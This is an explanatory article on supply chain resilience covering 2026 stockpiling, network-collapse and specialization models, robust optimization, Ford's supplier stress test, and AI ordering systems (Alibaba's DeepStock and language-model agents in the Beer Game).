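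Stocks of partly finished goods rose 0.8 percent at durable goods makers and 1.4 percent at other manufacturers. These increases are hard to interpret because partly finished goods accumulate both when a factory is busy and when products are waiting for a missing part.

The statistics don't record why a firm holds its stock, though sales sometimes give a clue. At American car dealers, inventories rose by 2.7 percent in the year to March 2026 while sales fell by 1.8 percent, so the extra cars were probably unsold stock rather than a planned reserve. Target's unwanted furniture and televisions in 2022 would also have raised the ratio of inventories to sales without protecting anyone from a shortage.

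### Stockpiling during the Iran war

In 2025 about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, some 20 million barrels a day, passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The Iran war disrupted trade in 2026 and raised the cost of oil-based materials, metals and freight.

SIG, a Swiss packaging maker, increased its inventory by about €80 million in the first half of the year, according to Occhino (2026), in *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon*. Ann-Kristin Erkens, then its finance chief and now its chief executive, told analysts that the company had "intentionally built some safety stocks". Polymers and aluminum had also become more expensive, so the same quantity of stock was worth more.

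SIG's free cash flow for the half-year was minus €32 million, more than €100 million better than a year earlier. Without the €80 million increase in inventory, and with nothing else changed, it would have been about plus €48 million. If capital and storage cost 10 percent a year, keeping that extra stock also costs about €8 million a year. Erkens said SIG might reduce the stock by the end of the year or keep it, depending on how volatile markets remained.

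In August, 81 percent of supply chain professionals surveyed by BSI, the British standards organization, said their businesses were stockpiling or building strategic buffers, or were about to. The figure combines firms that had acted with firms that only planned to, and it doesn't measure how much they bought. If 81 percent of firms each added 2 percent to their stock, and all firms were the same size, total inventories would rise by only 1.6 percent.

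A later survey by S&P Global and the consulting and software company GEP covers more firms, about 27,000 in more than 40 countries, but has some of the same limits. EconoTimes' *Manufacturers Build October Buffers as Supply Shortages Stay Elevated* (2026) says that reports of precautionary stockpiling reached a record worldwide in October. The North American indicator more than doubled in a month, but it tracks reports of stockpiling, so this does not mean that stocks doubled.

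Reports of stockpiling at a record high and a falling inventory-to-sales ratio can both be accurate. The survey is worldwide and covers reported changes in behavior, while the ratio covers all American inventories and falls whenever sales grow faster than inventories.

Stockpiling can also cause a slump in orders later, as GEP warned might happen in 2027. Suppose a factory uses 100 units a week and decides to hold six weeks' worth instead of four. If it builds the extra stock over ten weeks, it orders 120 units a week. If it later runs that extra stock down at the same speed, it orders 80. Its supplier's orders then fall by a third, even though the factory still uses 100 units a week.

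Reserves built before a crisis can ease a shortage. China had spent years filling its strategic oil reserves, so by June it could manage with imports of less than 7 million barrels a day, down from over 11.5 million before the war. Occhino writes that this helped push crude oil prices below $70 a barrel in early July. Analysts expected prices to climb toward $90 once China resumed heavy buying.

### How thin stocks can bring down a network

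*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which each firm makes one product from other firms' products. In the main simulations, every firm has six suppliers and six customers, chosen at random. No input can replace another, so a firm with plenty of five inputs and none of the sixth produces nothing.

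Each period has five steps:

1. Each firm's productivity changes at random, independently of the others'.
2. The firm produces its target amount, or as much as its scarcest input allows.
3. It orders enough of each input to hold κ + 1 times what its target requires for one period. If κ is 0, it buys only what the next period needs. If κ is 2, it also holds two periods' worth in reserve.
4. A supplier that cannot fill every order divides its goods in proportion to the orders.
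5. Part of all stock spoils, and each firm moves its target toward the lower of its demand and what its inputs would have let it make.

When a firm has a bad period, it delivers less than its customers ordered. Customers with enough stock in reserve keep producing and refill it later. The others produce less, leaving their own customers short, and lower their targets. If reserves are thin across the network, shortages spread faster than firms can recover, and output everywhere falls almost to zero.

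Martin and colleagues found that for each size of shock there is a critical level of stock, below which large networks eventually collapse and above which they keep running. When κ is 2.6, the network can withstand shocks with a σ of up to about 0.78, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of a firm's productivity.

Shocks of that size are severe for a single firm, because its productivity drops below 46 percent of its typical level in about one period in six. But the shocks are independent, so average productivity across 750 firms varies by only about 3 percent. The collapse therefore requires large shocks to individual firms, but not an economy-wide shock.

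The critical level has a simple formula when goods spoil very quickly and each firm has many suppliers. Let q be the number of periods' worth of reserve that survives spoilage. Among K suppliers, the one with the worst luck sees its productivity fall to about e^(−2σ√(ln K)) of its previous level. In each round, the output of the weakest firms relative to the average is multiplied by roughly

γ = q × e^(−2σ√(ln K)).

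If γ is above 1, the reserve more than makes up for the bad luck. If it is below 1, the weakest firms fall further behind each round until they pull down the average too. The critical reserve is the value of q that makes γ equal to 1:

q = e^(2σ√(ln K)).

| Size of shocks (σ) | Critical reserve with 6 inputs | Critical reserve with 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| 0.2 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
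| 0.3 | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| 0.4 | 2.92 | 3.53 |

These figures apply to goods that spoil almost completely each period, so they are not comparable with the simulation above, where a tenth spoils. A firm with more inputs needs a larger reserve of each, because at least one of its suppliers is more likely to have very bad luck.

A network just below its critical stock level can run for a long time before it fails. A network lasts about ten periods if its shocks are 10 percent larger than it can withstand, and about 100 if they are 1 percent larger, according to the formula for the time to collapse. Total output gives some warning on the safe side of the threshold, because it becomes more volatile as the network approaches it. In the main simulations, halving the distance to the threshold raises this volatility by about 40 percent.

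Being able to switch suppliers also helps. If a firm needs ten inputs and can choose among four suppliers for each, the collapse practically disappears. This assumes that firms switch immediately and that the suppliers' problems are independent, which is unlikely in a war or a pandemic.

### Why each firm's saving adds to the risk

Martin and colleagues argue that competition drives firms toward the critical level because holding stock is expensive, though their model doesn't include this cost.

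Suppose each of 100 firms can save $10,000 a year by cutting its reserve. Each cut raises the yearly chance of a collapse by 0.01 percentage points, and a collapse would cost every firm $5 million. A firm that makes the cut adds $500 a year to its own expected losses, so it gains a net $9,500. It also adds $49,500 to the combined expected losses of the other 99. If all 100 firms make the cut, each saves $10,000 a year, but its expected losses rise by $50,000.

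In a network with a threshold, the first cuts to stock would do almost no harm, but cuts past the threshold would do much more. Managers could reasonably conclude from their experience with the first cuts that further cuts were safe too.

Firms might still stop cutting stock before the network reaches the threshold, because shortages become more common as it gets close, and that gives each firm its own reason to hold more. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on what stock and shortages cost, which the model does not include.

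### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Ferrari and Pesaresi (2026), in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, reach a similar conclusion about how suppliers design their products. In their model, a supplier can make a product more valuable by specializing it, but fewer buyers can then use it. A manufacturer needs several inputs and can contact only a limited number of suppliers for each. It must find a compatible version of every input to produce anything.

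One example is an electric car maker that cannot find a suitable battery. Its factory stops, and the makers of its tires and cameras also lose sales. The battery maker has no reason to consider those losses when it decides how specialized its batteries should be.

Suppose a product needs ten inputs worth $1,000 each, one of which is a battery. A standard battery has a 95 percent chance of suiting the manufacturer, so its maker expects to earn $950. A specialized battery is worth $1,200 but has only an 85 percent chance, which raises the maker's expected earnings by $70, to $1,020. But the other nine inputs are useless without a battery, so their makers together lose an expected $900. If all ten suppliers specialize, the chance that the manufacturer finds everything it needs falls from about 60 percent to 20 percent.

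Ferrari and Pesaresi define resilience as the probability that production resumes in a given period after a disruption. By this definition, the most dangerous input may be one that is rarely disrupted. An input with a 1 percent chance of disruption and an 80 percent chance that the search for a replacement fails is riskier than one with a 5 percent chance of disruption and a 10 percent chance that the search fails.

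The model also has an opposing effect, in which specialized products leave more manufacturers searching and so make it easier for other suppliers to find buyers. Ferrari and Pesaresi show that this effect is the weaker of the two whenever a product needs more than one input, so suppliers specialize too much. They report that the conclusion still holds if manufacturers keep inventories or buy the same input from several suppliers. They propose paying manufacturers that are producing and setting compatibility standards like the European Union's rule on USB-C chargers.

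### Evidence for the models

Both results depend on the assumption that a single missing input stops production. This is realistic for a carmaker without brake controllers, but many firms can use a substitute or change a recipe. Martin and colleagues also leave out prices, which would normally direct scarce inputs to the firms that need them most. They argue that prices can't create missing goods in the short run.

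Martin and colleagues establish the threshold with simulations and mathematics, and leave tests against real data to later work. They cite the study of French importers in 2020 as evidence that both stocks and alternative suppliers limited losses, but it clearly supports only the claim about stocks. The study also compared individual firms, so it can't show whether a whole economy has a critical level of stock.

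Ferrari and Pesaresi's result is theoretical too. As evidence that replacing a supplier is slow, they cite a McKinsey report that a single search takes about three months at most organizations.

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who helped to create the threshold model, calls such models "plausible generative scenarios" in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) and writes that there is so far "no smoking gun" in the data. The models give a coherent reason to suspect that firms hold too little stock, but a government can't use them to work out how much more firms should hold.

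### The cost of large buffers

Raising American inventories from 1.33 to 1.42 months of sales would tie up almost $200 billion. At 10 percent a year for capital and storage, holding that extra stock would cost about $20 billion a year. Carreras Valle told Horwich that insuring against the worst case would be "incredibly costly", so firms hold enough stock for the risks they expect.

In Martin and colleagues' own model, holding too much stock causes problems. In their main simulations, a tenth of all stock spoils each period, and firms must keep replacing it. To supply households with one unit, a firm has to produce 1.72 units if κ is 2.6, two units if κ is 5 and three if κ is 10. If κ is 20, the economy can no longer produce enough to maintain its stocks. When κ is above 5, the orders that refill reserves can also cause lasting cycles in production, even without shocks.

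Goods lose value at very different rates, since fresh food spoils and clothes go out of fashion. In March 2026, American food stores held enough stock for about 23 days of sales, while clothing stores held enough for more than two months.

Holding a $1 million reserve costs $100,000 a year at 10 percent if the goods keep their value, and $300,000 if they lose a fifth of their value each year. If a shortage comes once a decade, the reserve has to prevent a loss of $1 million to break even in the first case and $3 million in the second. Stockpiling therefore makes the most sense for inputs that keep their value, are hard to replace and would stop production if they ran out.

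## Robust optimization and Ford's supplier stress test

A firm that can't afford to stockpile everything it buys needs to know which errors in its planning data and which supplier failures would hurt it most. Robust optimization addresses the errors by looking for a plan that stays feasible across a stated range of data, not only at the forecast values. A supplier stress test works out what the firm would lose if a particular supplier stopped delivering.

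### Small errors in 90 linear programs

The objective and constraints in a linear program use weighted sums of the decision variables, and each fixed weight is called a coefficient. If a truckload of tiles takes 1.2 hours to unload, then 1.2 is the coefficient of tile truckloads in the constraint on dock time.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how much optimal plans depend on exact coefficients. They used 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection for testing solvers.

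Ben-Tal and Nemirovski first had to decide which coefficients were uncertain. In *Robust optimization* (2002), they explain that they treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equality constraint or was a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem, while one such as 8.598819 is more likely a measurement or a forecast, accurate to three or four digits at best. They solved each program, randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01 percent, and checked whether the optimal plan still met its constraints.

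In 13 of the 90 programs, the plan missed at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of the required amount. The miss exceeded 100 percent in six of the 13 and reached 210,000 percent in the worst case, a program named PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

One of PILOT4's 410 constraints shows how this happens. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, the positive terms add about 104,958 and the negative terms subtract about 104,935, so the sum just meets the minimum. If every negative term is 0.1 percent larger in magnitude than the planner thought, the sum falls by 105, or about 450 percent of the requirement. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew errors of up to 0.1 percent at random, the plan broke this constraint half the time, and in 18 percent of the draws it fell short by more than 150 percent of the requirement.

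Making plans robust to errors of 0.1 percent worsened the objective value by less than 1 percent in every NETLIB program.

Of the 90 plans, 77 had no miss above 50 percent, so the experiment doesn't show that most optimal plans are this delicate. It also assumes that the planner can't break any constraint and must finalize every decision before the true values are known. A dispatcher who can hire another truck on the day is in a better position than this assumes.

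### Why an optimal plan leaves no slack

A plan isn't optimal if it can be improved without breaking a constraint, so the solver keeps improving it until the constraints prevent further gains. With two variables, the feasible plans usually form a polygon, and a best plan lies at one of its corners, where two constraints are met exactly. In PILOT4, the constrained sum equals its required minimum to within rounding error.

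If a plan leaves no slack in a constraint, and an error is as likely to tighten that constraint as to loosen it, the plan will break the constraint half the time. If the plan has ten such constraints with independent errors, the chance that it meets all ten is one in 1,024.

An error in a constraint doesn't always change the best plan. *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a guide from the solver maker Gurobi, gives an example in which loosening one constraint makes more plans feasible but leaves the best one unchanged. Changing a coefficient in another constraint tilts one side of the polygon of feasible plans and moves the corner that marks the best plan.

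### Choosing how many errors to guard against

The simplest protection, which A. L. Soyster studied in 1973, is to plan for every uncertain coefficient taking its worst value at once. The resulting plan is safe within the stated ranges but often wasteful, because many independent errors are rarely all unfavorable.

In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim published a version that lets the planner choose how many coefficients may go wrong together. Suppose a plan uses amounts x₁ to xₙ, none of them negative, and the total resources it needs must not exceed b. Each unit of xⱼ is expected to need āⱼ and could need up to âⱼ more. The planner picks a number Γ and requires

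Σ āⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼxⱼ) ≤ b.

With Γ = 0 this is the ordinary constraint, and with Γ = n it is Soyster's. The sum of the largest values looks awkward for a solver, but the following linear conditions are equivalent:

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γz + Σ pⱼ ≤ b, with z + pⱼ ≥ âⱼxⱼ and z, pⱼ ≥ 0.

Here z is a threshold that the solver chooses, and pⱼ covers the part of each overrun above it. The protected problem is still a linear program, so ordinary solvers can handle it.

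If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With 200 uncertain coefficients, the planner can keep that chance below 1 percent by setting Γ to 43, without protecting against all 200 errors.

A small example is a warehouse with 90 hours of dock time. A truckload of product A earns $100 and one of product B earns $90. Either should take an hour to unload, but if a product arrives badly packed, all its truckloads take 75 minutes. The table shows the most profitable plan for each Γ and the dock time it needs.

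| Γ | Loads of A | Loads of B | Profit | Hours if all goes well | Hours if A is slow | Hours if both are slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | $9,000 | 90 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | $7,600 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 72 | 0 | $7,200 | 72 | 90 | 90 |

The ordinary plan assigns every load to the more profitable product and leaves no spare time. With Γ = 1, the warehouse splits its loads evenly between the two products, because only one can be slow and a mix limits the total delay. That protection costs $1,400. Guarding against both delays costs another $400, and the warehouse goes back to a single product because mixing no longer helps.

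Whether the mixed plan is worth its price depends on what an overrun costs. If overtime costs $200 an hour, a slow product A adds $4,500 to the cost of the ordinary plan. If product B always arrives on time, the mixed plan is worth its price only when A is slow more than 31 percent of the time. If an overrun meant turning away a ship, a much smaller chance of A being slow would justify the mixed plan.

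Robustness can also worsen the planned result by more than it did for NETLIB. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed a radio antenna from 40 rings to limit its response in unwanted directions. On paper, the best design limited this response to 0.018, compared with a wanted response of about 1. The robust design allowed 0.065, more than three times as much. But when simulated errors of up to 0.1 percent affected the rings' settings, the first design gave unwanted responses of 97 or more, while the robust one stayed below 0.066.

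### Removing one supplier at a time

Robust optimization needs a range for every uncertain input, and nobody can give a sensible range for the likelihood that a particular factory will burn down. Ford had this problem with about 1,400 direct suppliers at 4,400 sites. Its managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of those sites would take two or three years and be obsolete by the time it was finished. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit one of its suppliers' suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

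David Simchi-Levi's group, then at MIT, worked with Ford for three years on a different method. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) calculate how much a disruption would cost before considering how likely it is. They reason that the cost often depends on how long a site is out of action, whatever the cause.

The method compares two durations. Time to recover is how long a site needs to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is the longest the company can keep meeting all demand while that site is down. If the time to survive is longer than the time to recover, the company can meet all demand until the site is back.

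To find the loss, a computer removes one site for its time to recover, t, and then looks for the company's best response. With a single layer of suppliers, a simplified version of the linear program is

minimize Σ fⱼlⱼ

subject to

- uⱼ + lⱼ ≥ dⱼt for each vehicle j,
- Σ rₖⱼuⱼ ≤ sₖ + Cₖt for each part k,
- uⱼ, lⱼ ≥ 0.

The company builds uⱼ vehicles of type j and loses lⱼ sales, each worth fⱼ in profit. Weekly demand is dⱼ. Each vehicle needs rₖⱼ units of part k. The company has sₖ units of that part in stock, and the suppliers still working can make Cₖ a week. The first constraint counts unmet demand as lost sales, and the second limits production to the parts available. To get the time to survive, the program sets every lⱼ to zero and finds the largest feasible t.

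Suppose a car maker sells 40 pickups and 60 sedans a week, with a profit of $8,000 on each pickup and $2,000 on each sedan. Every vehicle needs one set of seats and one sensor. Supplier A normally provides 60 sets of seats a week and can make up to 70, while supplier B normally provides 40 and can make up to 60. Supplier C makes all the sensors. The car maker has 120 sets of seats and 200 sensors in stock.

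| Supplier removed | Weekly spending | Time to recover | Time to survive | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seats) | $60,000 | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | $80,000 |
| B (seats) | $40,000 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | none |
| C (sensors) | $500 | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | $1,920,000 |

If A stops, B's maximum output and the stock provide 360 sets of seats for 400 vehicles, so the solver cuts 40 sedans. If C stops, the car maker has 200 sensors to cover eight weeks, and the solver allocates them all to pickups. The car maker spends less than 1 percent as much on C as on A, but losing C costs 24 times as much as losing A.

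### What Ford found and changed

Simchi-Levi and colleagues found no correlation between what Ford spent at a supplier's site and the profit it would lose if that site stopped. Some of the largest exposures were to makers of cheap, standard parts. At the time of the analysis, a stoppage at any one of 2,773 of the 4,534 sites would not have reduced Ford's production, while a stoppage at any one of 408 others would have had a very high impact. A two-week stoppage at one of the newly identified high-impact sites could cost Ford from several hundred thousand dollars to $2.5 billion in revenue.

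Companies tend to watch the suppliers of major components, which account for most of their spending. Ford was monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would have barely affected it. It planned to give about 1,500 additional sites a larger share of its risk-management resources. Ford had also largely overlooked a cheap sensor that many of its vehicles depended on. The purchasing team acknowledged that it relied on too few sources and drew up a plan to reduce the risk.

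The supply of cheap but critical parts is hard to protect. Ford buys too little from the suppliers to insist on a second factory, and a few companies often dominate the market. Ford could hold stock, but that conflicts with its lean methods. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning products to use standard components, so that Ford would buy more from each supplier and have more influence.

The same analysis can lead a company to cut its buffers. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that a very long time to survive may mean a company holds too much stock. In the example, the car maker could survive the loss of B for a week longer than B needs to recover, so a manager looking only at B might cut the stock of seats from 120 sets to 90. A stoppage at A would then cost $140,000 instead of $80,000, because the same seats protect against the loss of either A or B.

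The study describes how Ford redirected its attention, but doesn't measure whether the company lost less in later disruptions. Ford still lost a great deal of production in the 2021 chip shortage. That shortage began several layers down the supply chain and affected many parts at once, whereas the analysis at Ford considered the loss of one site at a time, mostly among direct suppliers.

### Recovery times that turn out to be wrong

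A supplier has reason to be optimistic about how fast it could recover, since admitting to a long delay might lose it business. Ford therefore checked suppliers' estimates against the time to survive, which doesn't depend on them. If a site's time to survive far exceeds its stated time to recover, even a large error in the estimate does little harm. Many of Ford's suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week, and those were the ones to question closely.

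If C in the example claimed it would recover in two weeks, the stress test would show no loss. But if C actually took eight weeks, the car maker would use up its sensors on both models in the first two weeks and build nothing for the next six. It would lose $2.64 million instead of $1.92 million.

It could save sensors for pickups from the first day, but if C recovered in two weeks, it would have given up $240,000 in sedan sales for nothing. Saving sensors loses less on average if the chance of an eight-week stoppage is above 25 percent. Simchi-Levi and colleagues developed an algorithm for this kind of choice. Managers rank the recovery times they care about, and the algorithm finds a response that can't be improved for one of those times without making it worse for another.

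Even an honest supplier may not know how long it would take to recover from a disruption. *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (Mitch Daniels School of Management, Purdue University, 2026) describes Simchi-Levi's work with the car parts maker Denso, which found that a ten-day stoppage at a chip wafer plant could take six to twelve months to recover from. A plant manager asked about recovery time might well count only the ten days of the stoppage.

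The linear program also assumes, optimistically, that the surviving suppliers can raise output to the limit at once and that rerouting parts adds no significant cost. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reviews real disruptions and concludes that buyers replace little of their lost supply in the first months, though much more over several years. If B couldn't expand beyond its usual 40 sets of seats a week, the loss from a stoppage at A would triple to $240,000.

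### Failures outside the stated range

Ben-Tal and colleagues state explicitly that a robust plan protects only when the actual data fall within the range the planner chose. For example, a stock level that allows for a five-week lead time is far too low if deliveries take eight weeks. A wider range would cover the longer delay at a higher cost, but the planner would first have to anticipate that such a delay was possible.

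The Bertsimas and Sim method protects a plan with little loss of performance, but this depends partly on errors being independent. A port strike can delay a hundred deliveries at once, and a plan with Γ = 43 may then fail.

Stress tests have a similar difficulty with simultaneous failures. The method can remove several sites at once, but Ford's 4,534 sites form about 10 million pairs and 15 billion groups of three, so someone has to choose which groups to test. When several car makers lose the same supplier, they may also turn to the same backup, which would have less capacity for each of them than a single company's test would suggest.

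*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) simulates the failure of groups of firms in the car industry. When five or fewer firms fail at first, the typical cascade removes no more than three firms, but certain small groups bring down as many as 99 on average. When ten fail at first, the median cascade removes 43 firms, and when 100 fail, it removes 189. So for small shocks, which firms fail matters more than how many, and a random sample of small groups could easily miss the dangerous ones.

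The simulated network loses capacity fastest around week 5, but 90 percent of the failures have not occurred until about week 15, and the later ones tend to involve larger firms. A company that mistook the slowdown after week 5 for the start of a recovery would underestimate its losses. The simulation probably exaggerates how long the losses continue, because its failed firms never return.

### Working backward from a loss

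In *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience*, Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues (2025) start with a significant loss, such as a 20 percent fall in American imports of copper wire, and calculate which combination of shortfalls in other countries would most probably cause it. They therefore don't have to choose the failures in advance. Bank regulators have long used the same approach to identify what would push a bank into distress.

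Canada is by far the largest source of lost wire at every level tested. In the scenario where half of imports disappear, Canada accounts for about 85,000 tons of the loss and Mexico, the next largest source, for about 9,000. The United States is itself among the main sources of trouble at the refining stage, because it exports refined copper to countries that make wire.

Further up the chain, the list of likely sources depends on the method of calculation. When Smith and colleagues traced a 5 percent loss back to copper ore, the top five sources were Turkey, Spain, Brazil, the United States and Georgia by one method, and Canada, the United States, Australia, Taiwan and Papua New Guinea by the other. Trade records also omit copper that a country processes at home. Because the analysis relies on past variation in trade, it would probably give little weight to kinds of disruption absent from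 the records.

Companies have continued to use the original, forward test. Simchi-Levi has applied it in several industries, according to SupplyChainBrain's *A Stress Test for Supply Chains, Part 2* (2021). The Mitch Daniels School of Management points to an early success. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used times to survive to predict that COVID-19 would force thousands of American and European plants to slow or close in mid-March, and many did. But the virus had reached both regions by then, and plants also closed to protect workers, so the closures are weak evidence for the method.

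Any response to losing a supplier needs some spare capacity to work. *CASCADE* (2026), which tests ways for software agents to revise plans after a disruption, limits part of its analysis to 73 supplier losses where both central and distributed planning found a feasible recovery. When there was no other supplier, or the others had too little capacity left, some demand could go unmet however good the planning was.

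## Learned ordering policies and AI agents

Robust optimization requires a planner to state in advance which conditions a plan must withstand. Some large retailers now use ordering software that learns from past sales instead. Researchers are also testing whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can place orders. Both can do well on average, but average performance is a poor guide to how a system copes with a rare shock or whether it would make the same decision twice.

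### How DeepStock decides what to order

By October 2025 Alibaba was using one neural network to order every product it sells directly on Tmall, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The method, which Xie and colleagues call DeepStock, uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries decisions in a simulation and adjusts itself toward the ones that score well. The simulation replays 90 days of demand for tens of thousands of products. If a product sold out during a day, Alibaba estimates the rest of that day's demand from the time it ran out.

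The score combines Alibaba's two proxy measures. The stockout rate is the share of days that end in a stockout, and the turnover time is the average time a unit spends in stock. A product that sells 20 units a day and has 300 left on a typical evening has a turnover time of 15 days.

Alibaba can change the weight of each measure. In one test, a percentage point of stockout rate counted as much as two days of turnover time. Weights like these give a firm little reason to prepare for rare disruptions. Suppose deliveries of a product sometimes stop for an extra 20 days. A reserve of 20 days' sales would cover the gap but add 20 days to the turnover time, which would hurt the score as much as 10 percentage points of stockout rate. The reserve improves the score only if it prevents stockouts on at least 10 percent of days, so the stoppages would have to happen about every 200 days. If they happened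 once every five years, the best-scoring policy would not include the reserve, even if the training data represented the risk perfectly.

A standard network would take in the data on a product and put out an order quantity. Early in training it might order a large amount when plenty of stock was already on its way. DeepStock's network instead produces a target, and the software calculates

order = target − stock on hand − stock on order, or zero if that is negative.

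If the neural network sets a target of 500 units when 350 are on hand and 200 are on the way, it orders nothing because the total of 550 already exceeds the target. This is the base-stock rule, except that the network can change the target each time it orders.

The network calculates the target from five numbers: recent demand, longer-term demand, a near forecast, a longer forecast and a constant. It sets the weight of each one. Higher demand therefore usually means a higher target, and one network can handle both a product that sells ten units a week and one that sells 10,000.

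Xie and colleagues tested these two features on 5,000 products from a later period. Without them, the same training method led to products being out of stock on a share of days that was 10.1 percentage points higher, and it held stock for 6.1 days longer. The features make obvious blunders less likely but don't rule them out, because the network could in principle learn to undo the features, for example by raising the target whenever stock is high.

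### Results on Tmall

Alibaba compared the new policy with its earlier software in three ways.

| Period and products | Compared with | Stockout rate | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, 10% of imported products | Other imported products, before and after | Down 0.83 points | Down 9.5 days |
| April 2025, imported products | Simulation of the earlier software | No clear difference | Down 1 day |
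| April 2025, domestic products | Simulation of the earlier software | No clear difference | Down 2 days |
| July–August 2025, imported products | Same months of 2024 | Not noticeably worse | Down 20% |

The first result probably overstates the benefit, because Alibaba chose products with inventory problems. Some of those problems were presumably due to chance and would have eased anyway. The last comparison doesn't control for other changes between the two years. The April simulation is the most informative, because it ran the earlier software with that month's actual delivery times. Alibaba estimates from the simulation that the new policy removed 350 million yuan of stock, about 7 percent of the total, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

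So Alibaba holds less stock and runs out no more often in ordinary months. None of these comparisons tested whether the smaller stock would be enough in a crisis. Alibaba chose July and August for the last one because they are calm months without major promotions. It aims to retrain the network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. Retraining helps the policy follow lasting changes in demand, but a brief disruption that happens once in ten years would appear in only about one 90-day period in 40.

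The training simulation also assumes that every order arrives after a fixed delay, typically five or seven days. Xie and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may hold too little stock if real lead times are highly random. They think the simplification is worthwhile because it makes training easier, and the policy did well in April with real, variable deliveries. But April was an ordinary month, so it didn't test the policy against unusual delays. In the worked example of the base-stock rule, allowing for a lead time that varied by about a week nearly tripled the safety stock.

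Alibaba had used reinforcement learning for some of its products since 2020, with a separate model for each group of similar products. That work dealt mainly with suppliers who, during the pandemic, delivered less than Alibaba had ordered. A single network for all products is easier to maintain than separate models, but a mistake in it can affect every product at once.

### Amazon's method

In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) describe a related approach that they report did well in experiments at the company. It also replays past demand, but it directly calculates how a small change in the network's settings would have changed total profit, then adjusts the settings in the direction that raises profit. The method can handle random lead times, so it doesn't need Alibaba's simplification.

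Xie and colleagues tried a method of this kind on Alibaba's data. Without the base-stock form, its share of days with stockouts was only 2.1 percentage points higher than DeepStock's, and it held stock for about a day less. The base-stock form therefore seems to matter much more for Alibaba's training method than for Amazon's.

A retailer can test any ordering policy by replaying the same demand records, because customers' demand does not depend on what the retailer orders. Suppliers' lead times depend more on those orders. Car makers that canceled chip orders in 2020 lost their place in the queue, and a simulation that replayed old lead times would not have shown that effect. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the need for an accurate simulator among the main limits of reinforcement learning.

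### Language models in the Beer Game

Long and colleagues gave each of the four positions in the Beer Game to a language model. Each agent saw its own stock, its unfilled orders and the latest order from its customer, and replied with the number of cases to order. In some games the agents also saw how much the retailer's customers were buying that week, had a limited budget, or both. The table shows the average cost of a 20-week game.

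| Model | No help | Customer demand | Budget limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |

Long and colleagues compared the results with games that more than 100 Georgia Tech students had played in teams. The average student team spent $3,207, and Qwen's best result was 80 percent lower.

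A few very bad teams raise the students' average, even though the researchers left out one that spent $208,920. The median team spent $1,735 and the best spent $695.50. Qwen's best result is 62 percent below the median and slightly below the best team's. Without help, GPT-5 mini spent on average 33 percent less than the average student team but 23 percent more than the median team. The comparison with the median slightly understates the model's performance, because the model's average includes some bad games.

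Students are also easy to beat. Sterman's human players had costs about ten times those of a tuned base-stock rule, so an agent that beats students may still do worse than ordinary ordering software.

The choice of model mattered more than any other factor. The best performer was one of the smallest models, which the paper calls Qwen-3 4B in its text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in its table of 20-week results. Two others, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Much stronger models were available by late 2026, and they may order more steadily.

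### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping customer demand and the instructions the same. GPT-5 mini's games cost $3,927 on average, but the worst cost $8,644. Qwen's games averaged $1,585, and the worst cost $2,847.

They call the pattern behind these differences agent bullwhip. Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, it concerns how much the order for a given week varies when the whole game is repeated. In week 15, for example, Qwen's retailer ordered nearly the same amount in every game, while the orders of its distributor and factory varied widely from game to game. The variation at each position also tended to grow as the game went on.

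To check that changes in demand weren't the cause, the researchers ran games in which customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still differed from game to game, and the differences were again largest far from the customer.

A small random choice can spread because later decisions build on it. Suppose the retailer's agent happens to raise its stock target by ten cases one week and returns to its usual target the next. It orders ten cases too many, then ten too few. The wholesaler's agent sees a surge and a slump, revises its forecast after each, and adds random choices of its own. Meanwhile, the retailer's extra cases arrive and change the stock level on which its agent bases later orders.

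Long and colleagues analyze this with a simple model in which each agent follows a base-stock rule but its target contains a random error with variance σ². At the k-th position from the customer, the variance of orders between games is at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

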